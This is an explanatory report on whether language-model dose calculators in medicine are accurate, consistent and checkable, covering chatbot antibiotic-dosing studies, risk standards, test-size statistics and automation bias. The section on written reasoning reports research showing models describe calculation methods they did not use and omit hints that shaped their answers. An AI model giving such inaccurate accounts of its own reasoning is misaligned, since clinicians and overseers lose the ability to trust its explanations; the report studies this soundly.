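In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three invented cases of acute kidney injury, two of which involved children on continuous dialysis. Six investigators entered each case between July and September 2025. They compared the answers with doses they had agreed on from the literature and with Lexicomp, a drug reference common in hospitals. Each investigator also entered the cases into one chatbot three times to measure how much the daily dose varied relative to the lowest answer.

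| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Mean variation on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

Claude's two agreement figures differ so much because the literature and Lexicomp sometimes recommend different doses, so its error rate depends on which is used as the reference. The variation between its answers when a question is repeated is harder to excuse. At worst it reached 1,000%, meaning that the same chatbot answered the same question with one dose eleven times as high as another.

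In one answer, Claude used sound equations for a 10 kg toddler but then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day, when the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg. It also misstated its own dose as 13 to 17 mg/kg an hour, ten times the actual rate. Underdosing an antibiotic can leave a severe infection untreated, and Hambrick and colleagues warn that the equations make such an answer look more trustworthy than it is. The chatbot versions tested are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

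There is less evidence on anticoagulant doses. *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots' answers with expert answers to 11 common questions about five anticoagulants, which tests explanation more than dosing. In research on other kinds of machine learning, only three of the 14 studies on warfarin doses in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reported any safety outcomes.

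A test of anticoagulant doses would have to cover several drugs, because their rules differ. The usual dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. It drops to 2.5 mg twice a day only if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The 78-year-old woman, who weighs 60 kg, meets only the weight criterion, so she should get the full dose of apixaban even though she needs a reduced dose of rivaroxaban. A model that applied the rivaroxaban rule to apixaban would give her half the dose she needs.

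When a patient switches opioids, clinicians commonly cut the calculated dose by 25% to 50%, because tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another, as *Beyond the Ladder* explains. If the conversion table gives 60 mg of morphine a day, the patient would start on 30 to 45 mg. A system that presented 60 mg as the dose could give up to twice the intended amount and still score perfectly on a test of the conversion.

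Clinicians also disagree on which opioid conversion table to use. In the Saudi study *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a pharmacist described asking three doctors to convert the same patch to oral morphine and getting three different answers. A hospital would have to settle on one table, and on how much to reduce the converted dose, before it could judge whether a language-model calculator was right.

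### How often clinicians get doses wrong

*Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pooled 61 studies from 29 countries or regions. On average, 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administered doses involved an error. These figures cover every kind of medication error. The rates in individual studies ranged from 1.5% to 65.6% of prescriptions, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

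*Medication prescribing errors in a pediatric inpatient tertiary care setting* (Al-Jeraisy, Alanazi and Abolfotouh, 2011) reports that dose errors were the most common type in 2,380 orders at one Saudi hospital, at 22.1%. Many medication errors are minor. HSIB quotes an estimate of 237 million a year in England, of which 66 million could matter clinically.

For adults on anticoagulants, the error rate depends on which patients are counted. In the trial data reported in *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome*, 139 of the 229 patients on the reduced dose (61%) did not meet the criteria for it. Another eight patients should have had the reduced dose but got the full one, so 147 of all 2,290 patients (6.4%) got the wrong dose. A Vietnamese study, *Oral anticoagulant prescribing and DOAC dosing appropriateness*, found that 17 of 39 reduced rivaroxaban doses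 were potentially inappropriate. Doctors may be so wary of bleeding that they leave some patients underprotected against stroke.

These rates cannot be compared directly with a model's score on test questions, because the clinicians were treating real patients, often under pressure, and the researchers counted errors differently. Where a validated calculator is available, a model should be compared with that calculator rather than with an unaided clinician. In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, a randomized trial with simulated child resuscitations, nurses got 14 of 20 drug doses wrong with their usual methods and none of 20 with a conventional dose app, so a language-model calculator would have to do at least as well as the app.

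### What a second check catches

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) distinguishes an independent check, in which each nurse works separately without sharing information, from a primed check, in which one nurse suggests to the other what to find.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Westbrook and colleagues found that these primed (non-independent) checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check, though each double check took 6.4 minutes on average. Errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, according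 to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study (2020). Those nurses may have been more careful, or picked the doses that most needed checking.

Other evidence on double checks is also discouraging. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the faulty step without noticing that it was wrong.

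HSIB also distinguishes checking that the syringe matches the prescription from checking that the prescription is right. In Felicity's case, a syringe with 15,000 units matched the prescription, so to catch the error, the second nurse would have had to calculate the dose from Felicity's weight and the recommended dose per kilogram. The same applies to a dose from a language-model calculator, because a nurse who sees the answer first is doing a primed check.

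### Limits, drug lists and pharmacists

Fixed code can apply some checks every time, but each one catches only certain errors. A single maximum that allows for very large adults would have let Felicity's 15,000 units through. A per-kilogram limit would have blocked that dose, which came to 987 units/kg instead of the intended 100. But if someone had entered her weight as 152 kg, the dose would have passed, because it would have been exactly 100 units/kg of the entered weight. Only a check of weight against age would catch that error, since no four-year-old weighs 152 kg. A weight of 33.5 kg is unusual at that age but possible, so the system should ask staff to weigh the child again.

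Limits per kilogram also need an overall cap. *Are pediatric drug errors occurring in your ED?* describes an order for gentamicin, an antibiotic, at 2.5 mg/kg for a 100 kg child. That comes to 250 mg, though the maximum for an adult was 80 to 120 mg. The code should therefore use the smaller of the weight-based dose and the maximum dose. It also needs a minimum, because a dose of 100 units for Felicity would have left her clot untreated.

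These limits have to stop the calculation. Eleven of the apps that Huckvale and colleagues tested flagged extreme glucose readings, but only one refused to calculate. HSIB also mentions dose banding, in which software rounds each result to a predefined dose. If the predefined doses depended on the child's weight, 15,000 units would not be an option for a 15 kg child.

A fixed list of drugs prevents the model from improvising. If a drug has no tested specification, the system should decline to give a dose. Each entry should name the product and its strength as well as the drug, because paracetamol drops can be five times as concentrated as the syrup.

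No dose limit would catch the 2 units of insulin given to the child who needed 1, because 2 units is a normal dose for other patients, as is 20 mg of rivaroxaban. In such cases, the system has to require the relevant input. An insulin calculator should not give a correction dose until it has the time and size of the last one.

For the most dangerous drugs, a pharmacist can confirm the dose before anyone gives it. The ward where Felicity was treated had no specialist pharmacist at the weekend. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Better pharmacist access needed to stop paediatric drug errors, concludes report*, HSIB thought a daily review of her chart would have offered a chance to verify the dose. The pharmacists in the Saudi study likewise caught conversion errors only when they happened to review the order. If a hospital relies on pharmacists to catch dose errors, its software should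 hold the order until a pharmacist approves it, with a separate procedure for emergencies.

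## How low the error rate must be and how to show it

A pharmacist can stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, but pharmacists also miss errors, and every wrong order adds to their work. The manufacturer therefore has to set a limit on how often its calculator may be wrong and show that the calculator stays within it. Showing that errors are rare takes far more test cases than MedCalc-Bench contains.

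### Setting a target under ISO 14971

Manufacturers usually set such limits under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its third edition, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO, 2019), defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard specifies no acceptable level and therefore no maximum error rate for a calculator.

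The manufacturer starts by describing the intended use and any misuse it can foresee. It then lists the hazards (potential sources of harm, such as a wrong dose on the screen) and works out how each could hurt a patient. For each harm it estimates the severity and the probability. Van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, splits the probability into two factors:

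probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, such as a nurse being about to give a wrong dose. P2 is the chance that this situation then leads to harm. The split is optional, but it is useful for calculators because a benchmark score helps estimate only P1.

If the risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria, the manufacturer has to reduce it. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group behind the standard, gives an order of preference: a design that makes the hazard impossible, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For a dose calculator, fixed code removes the model's arithmetic errors by design, and a hard maximum dose is a protective measure. An instruction for clinicians to verify the result is a warning, so it falls in the least preferred category.

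If the risk that remains after risk controls (the residual risk) is still too high and cannot practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer must change the device, narrow its use or abandon it. The last step is to judge all the residual risks together, because many small risks can add up to a large one, as they might in a product with dozens of calculators.

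In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, but the guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. In the final draft it put to a vote, ISO (2025) advised setting the acceptance criteria at the start of development. That advice seems just as sensible for the excluded devices, because a developer who waits until the end can choose whatever limit the finished product meets.

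### One accuracy figure for two outputs

Body-mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. A woman who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has an index of 22.9, in the normal range. If the system misreads her height as 1.57 m, it gets 28.4 and classes her as overweight. She might receive unnecessary advice about her diet unless she or her doctor notices the mistake.

Overlooking a child's active insulin is more dangerous. In the previous section's example, this error doubled the child's correction dose. Too much insulin can cause severe low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures or death.

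Suppose hospitals use one language-model calculator for body-mass index and another for insulin doses, each 1,000 times a day. If both are 99% accurate, each produces ten wrong results a day. Suppose also that one wrong body-mass index in 1,000 causes a minor harm, and one wrong insulin dose in 20 causes a severe one. (These two rates are invented for the example.) The body-mass index calculator then causes a minor harm every 100 days, and the insulin calculator causes a severe harm every two days. To cause harm as rarely as the body-mass index calculator, the insulin calculator would need an error rate of 0.02% instead of 1%, and each harm would still be worse.

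The severity of an error depends on both the number and how people use it. An error in body-mass index matters more when clinicians use the index to decide whether a patient qualifies for surgery.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combine the frequency and severity of violations in one figure for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, counting low, medium and high severity as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

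These weights were not designed for drug doses, and they count a tenfold overdose as only four times as bad as a minor error. A calculator that makes minor errors in 3% of cases scores 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, while one that gives a tenfold overdose in 0.5% of cases scores 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 and so looks safer. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm in 1% of cases behind safe behavior in the other 99%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. A test of dose calculators should therefore report the most dangerous errors separately from any average.

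### How many error-free cases it takes

A perfect test score doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If a system errs at a rate p, the chance that it gets n independent cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. At any higher error rate, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time.

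| Independent cases, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong results this allows at 1,000 calculations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 280 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 1,100 | 0.27% | 2.7 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

The first row uses the nine dose questions that ChatGPT-4o and Claude answered perfectly in the study of pediatric nurses. It uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few cases. The current MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 cases, and a perfect score on all of them would still be consistent with almost three wrong results a day in a system that does 1,000 calculations a day. Actual scores are well below perfect. At the same volume, a system with 97% accuracy gets 30 calculations wrong a day, or about 11,000 a year.

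If the test finds one error in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

A second program can supply the expected answers for 30,000 test cases in seconds, so fixed code is quick to test. Testing how accurately a system reads records takes much longer, because a person has to establish the right inputs for each case. At five minutes per record, 30,000 records would take 2,500 hours.

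Adding a second check and testing it separately may reduce the number of records needed to show a low error rate. If the system misreads fewer than 1% of records and the check misses fewer than 1% of those errors, fewer than 1 in 10,000 get through. By the 3/n rule, showing the first rate takes 300 records without an error, and showing the second takes 300 errors, all caught by the check. But at an error rate of 1%, collecting 300 natural errors takes 30,000 records. Testers could plant errors instead, but these may be easier to spot. A check that passes this test may still miss the errors that matter most, such as a normal-looking creatinine from the wrong admission.

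### Related cases and missing patients

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,100 cases are really 20 calculations on each of 55 patients. If a confusing record spoils all 20 of a patient's calculations, the test amounts to only 55 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 5% instead of 0.27%. For weaker correlation, a standard approximation is

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

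where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors on the same patient. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces 1,100 cases to about 380 and nearly triples the bound, to 0.8%. A test without any errors also gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to assume a value or use one case per patient.

Running the same cases again does not solve this problem, because it adds no new patients. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs of clinical agents, but from only 50 tasks in five families. They therefore also calculated uncertainty by family, and treated the result as a rough check where only two or three families produced any orders.

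The bound also applies only to patients like those in the test. If 2% of a hospital's patients are on dialysis, the test includes none of them, and the system makes errors on half of them, its error rate at that hospital is at least 1%. A perfect score on 1,100 other patients would not reveal this. If 50 of the 1,100 are children, the bound for children is about 6%. A hospital that treats children needs enough of them in the test to support a separate claim about them.

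If developers repair a system until it passes a set of test cases, those cases are no longer independent evidence, and the 3/n rule requires a fresh set. Errors in the answer key or grading can also limit what a test shows. By Krohn-Grimberghe's count, about 1.7% of the cases in the corrected benchmark still have a faulty key or faulty grading. At a similar rate, a test of 30,000 cases would produce about 500 false alarms, and someone would have to review each one to find out whether the system had made any real errors.

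### Being right every time

If a system is right 99% of the time, independently on each run, ten runs will all be right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A hospital that recalculated a patient's dose on ten consecutive days would then have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong dose.

A system with an average accuracy of 99% can be right every time for 99 patients in 100 and wrong every time for the other one. Repeating the test reveals random errors because the answers vary, but finding constant errors requires comparing the answers with a correct one. For this reason, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests audits of health records, reports the average accuracy, the share of cases that are right on every run, and the share on which all runs agree, whether right or wrong.

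Recent tests have found both kinds of error. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a language model without extra aids sorted each of 50 medical scenarios by urgency ten times. It was right every time on 28 and wrong every time on 12, so its average accuracy was at most 76%. With independent errors at that rate, it would have been right every time on only about three scenarios. The paper's own system was right every time on 47.

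The strongest models in *EarthRecord* (2026), which asks about land changes in satellite data, were similarly consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 193 of 226 questions correctly on all three runs, got 20 wrong on all three, and had mixed results on only 13. GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100. On questions that required calculating from recorded variables, the six leading models scored an average of 2.4 points lower when they had to be right three times instead of once.

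Models' answers vary more on open-ended medical tasks. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers on all five runs for 71% to 75% of text questions about health records, depending on the setup. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a review system ten times on each of 190 British patients and found highly consistent results for only 27 (14.2%). These tasks require more judgment than applying a formula, so a calculator should vary less. But doses can also vary a great deal, as Hambrick and colleagues found when they repeated their antibiotic questions.

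A score can hide this variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small open models the same clinical tasks five times and compared the orders they wrote. With random sampling, Llama 3.1 8B wrote orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of those tasks, the runs differed in a coded value, a dose or the substance to test for. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked all five runs as failed, so its score did not vary. These models are far weaker than current leading ones, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not expect these rates to generalize.

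The share of tasks with any difference can only rise as the number of runs increases, so a vendor who ran each case three times would look better than one who ran it ten times. Comparing the share of pairs of runs that differ is fairer. For the same Llama model at a near-zero temperature, 11 of 21 tasks showed some difference, but only 33% of pairs of runs differed.

Clinicians also phrase the same request in different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. A text-only calculator would probably do better, because most wrong answers concerned images and the questions were drawn from those that some model had already failed. Rabanser and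 colleagues tested 15 models on web research and customer service, with five runs and five rewordings of each task. The models differed widely in how well they handled rewording, and 24 months of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Hospitals may have to repeat error-rate tests after a software update, even if the model stays the same. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers changed with the underlying software library, although the settings should have made them repeatable.

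### Agreement among several runs

Developers can catch random errors by running the model several times and taking the most common answer. If each run is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, at least three of five runs will be wrong in 0.026% of cases. At 1,000 calculations a day, wrong results would fall from 30 a day to about one every four days.

Suppose instead that 20 of those 30 wrong answers come from notes that the model misreads on every run. The vote removes almost all of the other ten but none of the 20. All five runs agree on each of the 20, so these wrong answers look especially trustworthy.

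The result of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers split, as *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains. If two of five runs give the right answer, it wins when the other three all give different answers but loses when they all give the same wrong one.

Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. Ye and colleagues recomputed disputed MedCalc-Bench answers by a vote of five runs, but physicians who checked 50 of the recomputed answers still rejected about a quarter (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%).

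All five runs used the same model. A mix of models may help, but different models can make the same mistakes. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. On one of them, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the correct answer in the key was a pulse check. No independent clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so some of these "errors" may be faults in the key. The models' agreement doesn't show whether they or the key were wrong.

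*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more prone to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for exam performance. The study compared related prompts rather than repeated runs of the same prompt. An association across models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does suggest that buyers shouldn't treat consistency as a substitute for accuracy.

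Disagreement between runs is a more useful signal than agreement. If three runs read a creatinine of 1.2 and two read 0.8, the system can stop and show the doctor both values with their dates. In a tool-based design, it makes sense to compare the inputs before the code runs, because the final dose alone would not show which value was in doubt.

### Limits that regulators and other industries use

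The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule for software that recommends changes to insulin treatment from glucose-sensor data. The rule, *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018), requires manufacturers to minimize dosing errors and reduce the risk from any that remain "to a clinically acceptable level", but it does not set an error rate. The software must not be intended for automated dosing. According to FDA's *Product Classification*, the rule covers insulin dose calculators that use readings from continuous glucose monitors.

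For some of the monitors themselves, the agency does give numbers. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets these limits for adults, among others:

| Monitor reading | Share that must be close to the blood value | Share that must not be far off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
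| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

The 95% lower confidence bound has to exceed each percentage, so a small study with a good average can still fail. Even if no reading were more than 40% off, a manufacturer would need about 300 independent readings to show that over 99% are within that limit. The rule also bans the most dangerous mistakes. When the monitor shows less than 70, no matching blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it shows more than 180, none may be below 70.

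These percentages would be far too lenient for a calculator, because a sensor has unavoidable measurement noise and a formula does not. But unlike a single 5% tolerance band, the rule treats small and large errors differently and specifies the errors that must not occur. Even a study that found none of these errors wouldn't show that they never happen. With none in 10,000 independent readings, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is about 3 in 10,000.

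Other industries set much lower limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose top level requires a dangerous-failure probability below 1 in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the first would take 300,000 error-free trials, and demonstrating the second would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. Nobody could demonstrate the second by testing alone, so the evidence would have to come partly from the design.

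### Perfection, existing calculators or clinicians

The acceptable error rate also depends on what a language-model calculator should be compared with. For arithmetic, perfection is a realistic standard. Tested code gets the same sum right every time, so even one model error in 10,000 cases is hard to justify. Kelly and colleagues likewise expect perfect consistency on elementary tasks.

Perfection is less realistic for reading records, because notes can be ambiguous and physicians sometimes disagree about which value a question refers to. ISO 14971 assumes that some risk remains in any device, and no finite test can show an error rate of zero. A hospital that insisted on perfection would also continue to have the errors its staff make today.

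Regulators mostly compare new calculators with existing ones. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider the state of the art, and van Vroonhoven mentions data on similar devices as one way to judge the overall residual risk. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This comparison helps prevent a worse tool from replacing a good one, but the standard is low if the existing product is poor, such as one of the faulty insulin apps. A fair comparison also has to include the person who types values into a conventional calculator, since the language model takes over that step.

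The argument for comparing the system with clinicians under ordinary conditions is that patients benefit from any tool that makes fewer harmful errors than clinicians do. However, published error rates for clinicians vary so widely that a vendor could make almost any product look good by choosing which study to compare it with. A software error can also affect many more patients than a prescriber's slip, which usually affects only one. The QRISK2 fault affected more than 250,000.

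Whether a language-model calculator seems safe enough can depend on what it is compared with. In the simulated resuscitations described earlier, a language model that got five of the 20 doses wrong would look much safer than the unaided nurses (14 wrong) and much worse than the dose app (none). Where no validated tool exists for the task, a trial of clinicians with and without the language-model calculator would be more informative than one that compares clinicians with the calculator alone.

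Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with a system's autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but could be unacceptable working on its own. For a dose calculator, that review is sufficient only if the clinician catches nearly all of the dangerous errors.

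## Whether clinicians can check the result

To catch a calculator's errors, someone must be able to recompute the result from its inputs and trace every input to the patient's record, and a busy clinician must be able to notice when something is wrong. "Verifiable" can refer to any of these abilities, and one does not guarantee the others.

Suppose the system takes the 78-year-old woman's creatinine of 0.8 from last year's admission. Her doctor can recompute the clearance, get the displayed 54.9 mL/min, and find the 0.8 in her record. But the doctor will catch the error only by reading the date next to the value or remembering that there is a newer result.

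### What a usable trace contains

In the system of Zhong and colleagues, the calculation trace also includes the evidence for the rule and the generated code, which help an engineer find the faulty step. A doctor needs a shorter trace that says more about the record. For the same patient, with the right creatinine, it could look like this:

| Part of the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| Calculator | Cockcroft–Gault with actual weight, version 2.1 |
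| Age and sex | 78, female (registration data) |
| Weight | 60 kg ("Weight on admission 60 kg", nursing note, yesterday) |
| Creatinine | 1.2 mg/dL (laboratory result, today) |
| Value not used | Creatinine 0.8 mg/dL (last year's admission) |
| Calculation | 62 × 60 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.2) = 36.6 mL/min |
| Dose rule | 50 mL/min or below: 15 mg once daily (Xarelto label, March 2026) |
| What would change the dose | Creatinine below 0.88 mg/dL, or weight above 82 kg |

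Clinicians can see from the row for the unused value that the two creatinine results conflict, without searching the chart. The last row shows how large an error would have to be to matter.

A link to the source does not by itself make a claim easy to check. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests systems that answer clinical questions, points out that readers may still have to find the supporting passage in the cited document. Its test checks whether each claim has a citation, whether the quoted words appear in the source, and whether the quotation alone fully supports the claim.

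The sources that language models cite in medical answers often don't support those answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged that only 60.6% of the cited sources supported the system's answer, and that for about one question in five, none did.

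Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a more convenient kind of link. Clicking on a sentence in a summary opens the original note at the matching sentence. The software matches sentences by similarity of meaning and counts a match as verified if its score is above a fixed threshold. That would be risky for a calculator, which needs numbers to match exactly, because "creatinine 0.8" and "creatinine 1.2" probably score as very similar.

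### Written reasoning and executed code

A model that calculates without code can also write out steps that look much like a calculation trace, but it generates them as text, and they may not describe how it reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

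Models trained to reason at length before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Neither experiment was about medicine, and newer models may do better. Still, if a doctor's question mentions that the patient "usually takes 20 mg", that remark could influence which creatinine value the model picks without appearing in its explanation.

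Clinicians can check the arithmetic without knowing how the model did it. If the formula and inputs on the screen are right and their own calculation gives the same result, the result is right. Written steps can also expose a wrong method, as they did when Wang and colleagues saw a man's sodium corrected with the wrong coefficient. But clinicians have to redo the calculation themselves. With executed code, the program logs the inputs it received and the result it returned, so nobody has to rely on the model's account of the calculation.

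A model's explanations deserve more suspicion when they concern judgments, such as why it chose one creatinine value over another or called a history "slightly suspicious". Clinicians can't recompute these judgments, so they have to check them against the patient's record.

Executed code also leaves some errors for the reader to find. In *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025) connected a chatbot to tested calculator code. On prompts in full sentences, its calculation error rate was 0%, compared with 16.8% for the model alone. But only 86.4% of its answers were right, so the rest contained other kinds of errors. On prompts in medical shorthand, its calculation error rate was 2.4%.

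Written reasoning can help doctors even if it is an unreliable record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of explanation in radiology. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step explanations raised physicians' accuracy by about 12 percentage points over no AI support, while the model's standard output raised it by 5 points. These are averages for diagnosis, and they don't show what happens when the explanation is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations with significant errors still increased physicians' agreement with a diagnosis. In another study it cites, visual explanations did not undo the harm of biased AI advice.

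### Wrong advice about prescriptions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The FDA considers it when judging whether clinicians can independently review a recommendation, though Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the agency cites only one article, from 2004. Many medical experiments on automation bias concern diagnosis, but prescribing experiments more closely resemble the use of a dose calculator.

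Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs in nine simulated cases. Each case included one drug that the patient should not get as ordered, sometimes because the dose was wrong. Every student did some cases with no alerts, some with correct alerts, and some with faulty alerts that missed the real error and flagged a safe drug instead.

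Without alerts, the students missed the error in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8%, and faulty ones raised it to 78%. The students also left out the safe drug in 64% of the cases with faulty alerts. The researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them against the drug reference built into the software. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no clear difference. Although the participants were students, the experiment is good evidence that telling people to double-check does not make them do it.

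Doctors did better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated intensive care ward, 38 doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% if asking a senior colleague is also counted. Junior and senior doctors did not differ clearly.

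The conditions made errors unusually easy to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew that no one had yet tested the tool on current patients. Eye-tracking of 19 doctors showed that they looked longer at the screen when a recommendation was unsafe, but didn't check the chart or the monitor more often. They seem to have noticed that the dose was far from their own. Noticing this would not help them catch a normal-looking dose, such as the woman's 20 mg of rivaroxaban.

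### Wrong advice about diagnosis

Several newer experiments examine diagnosis, and some are randomized. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) randomized 260 simulated consultations. Chanda and colleagues had physicians answer questions before and after seeing their system's advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

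| Experiment | Participants | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training | Diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got only correct advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%) |
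| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% when they could not see it |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | Correct ratings fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46% |

In the Pakistani trial, ChatGPT's advice was wrong in only three of the six cases. The adjusted difference between the groups was 14 points, so if all of it came from those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. Use was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The physicians' training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but it did not prevent the loss. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the loss.

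Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. They rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 19.8% for the least experienced.

Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. Physicians judged the support themselves, so part of the gap may reflect how plausible the wrong answer already seemed. But a calculation trace could have the same effect, since a genuine quotation with an old date looks like evidence.

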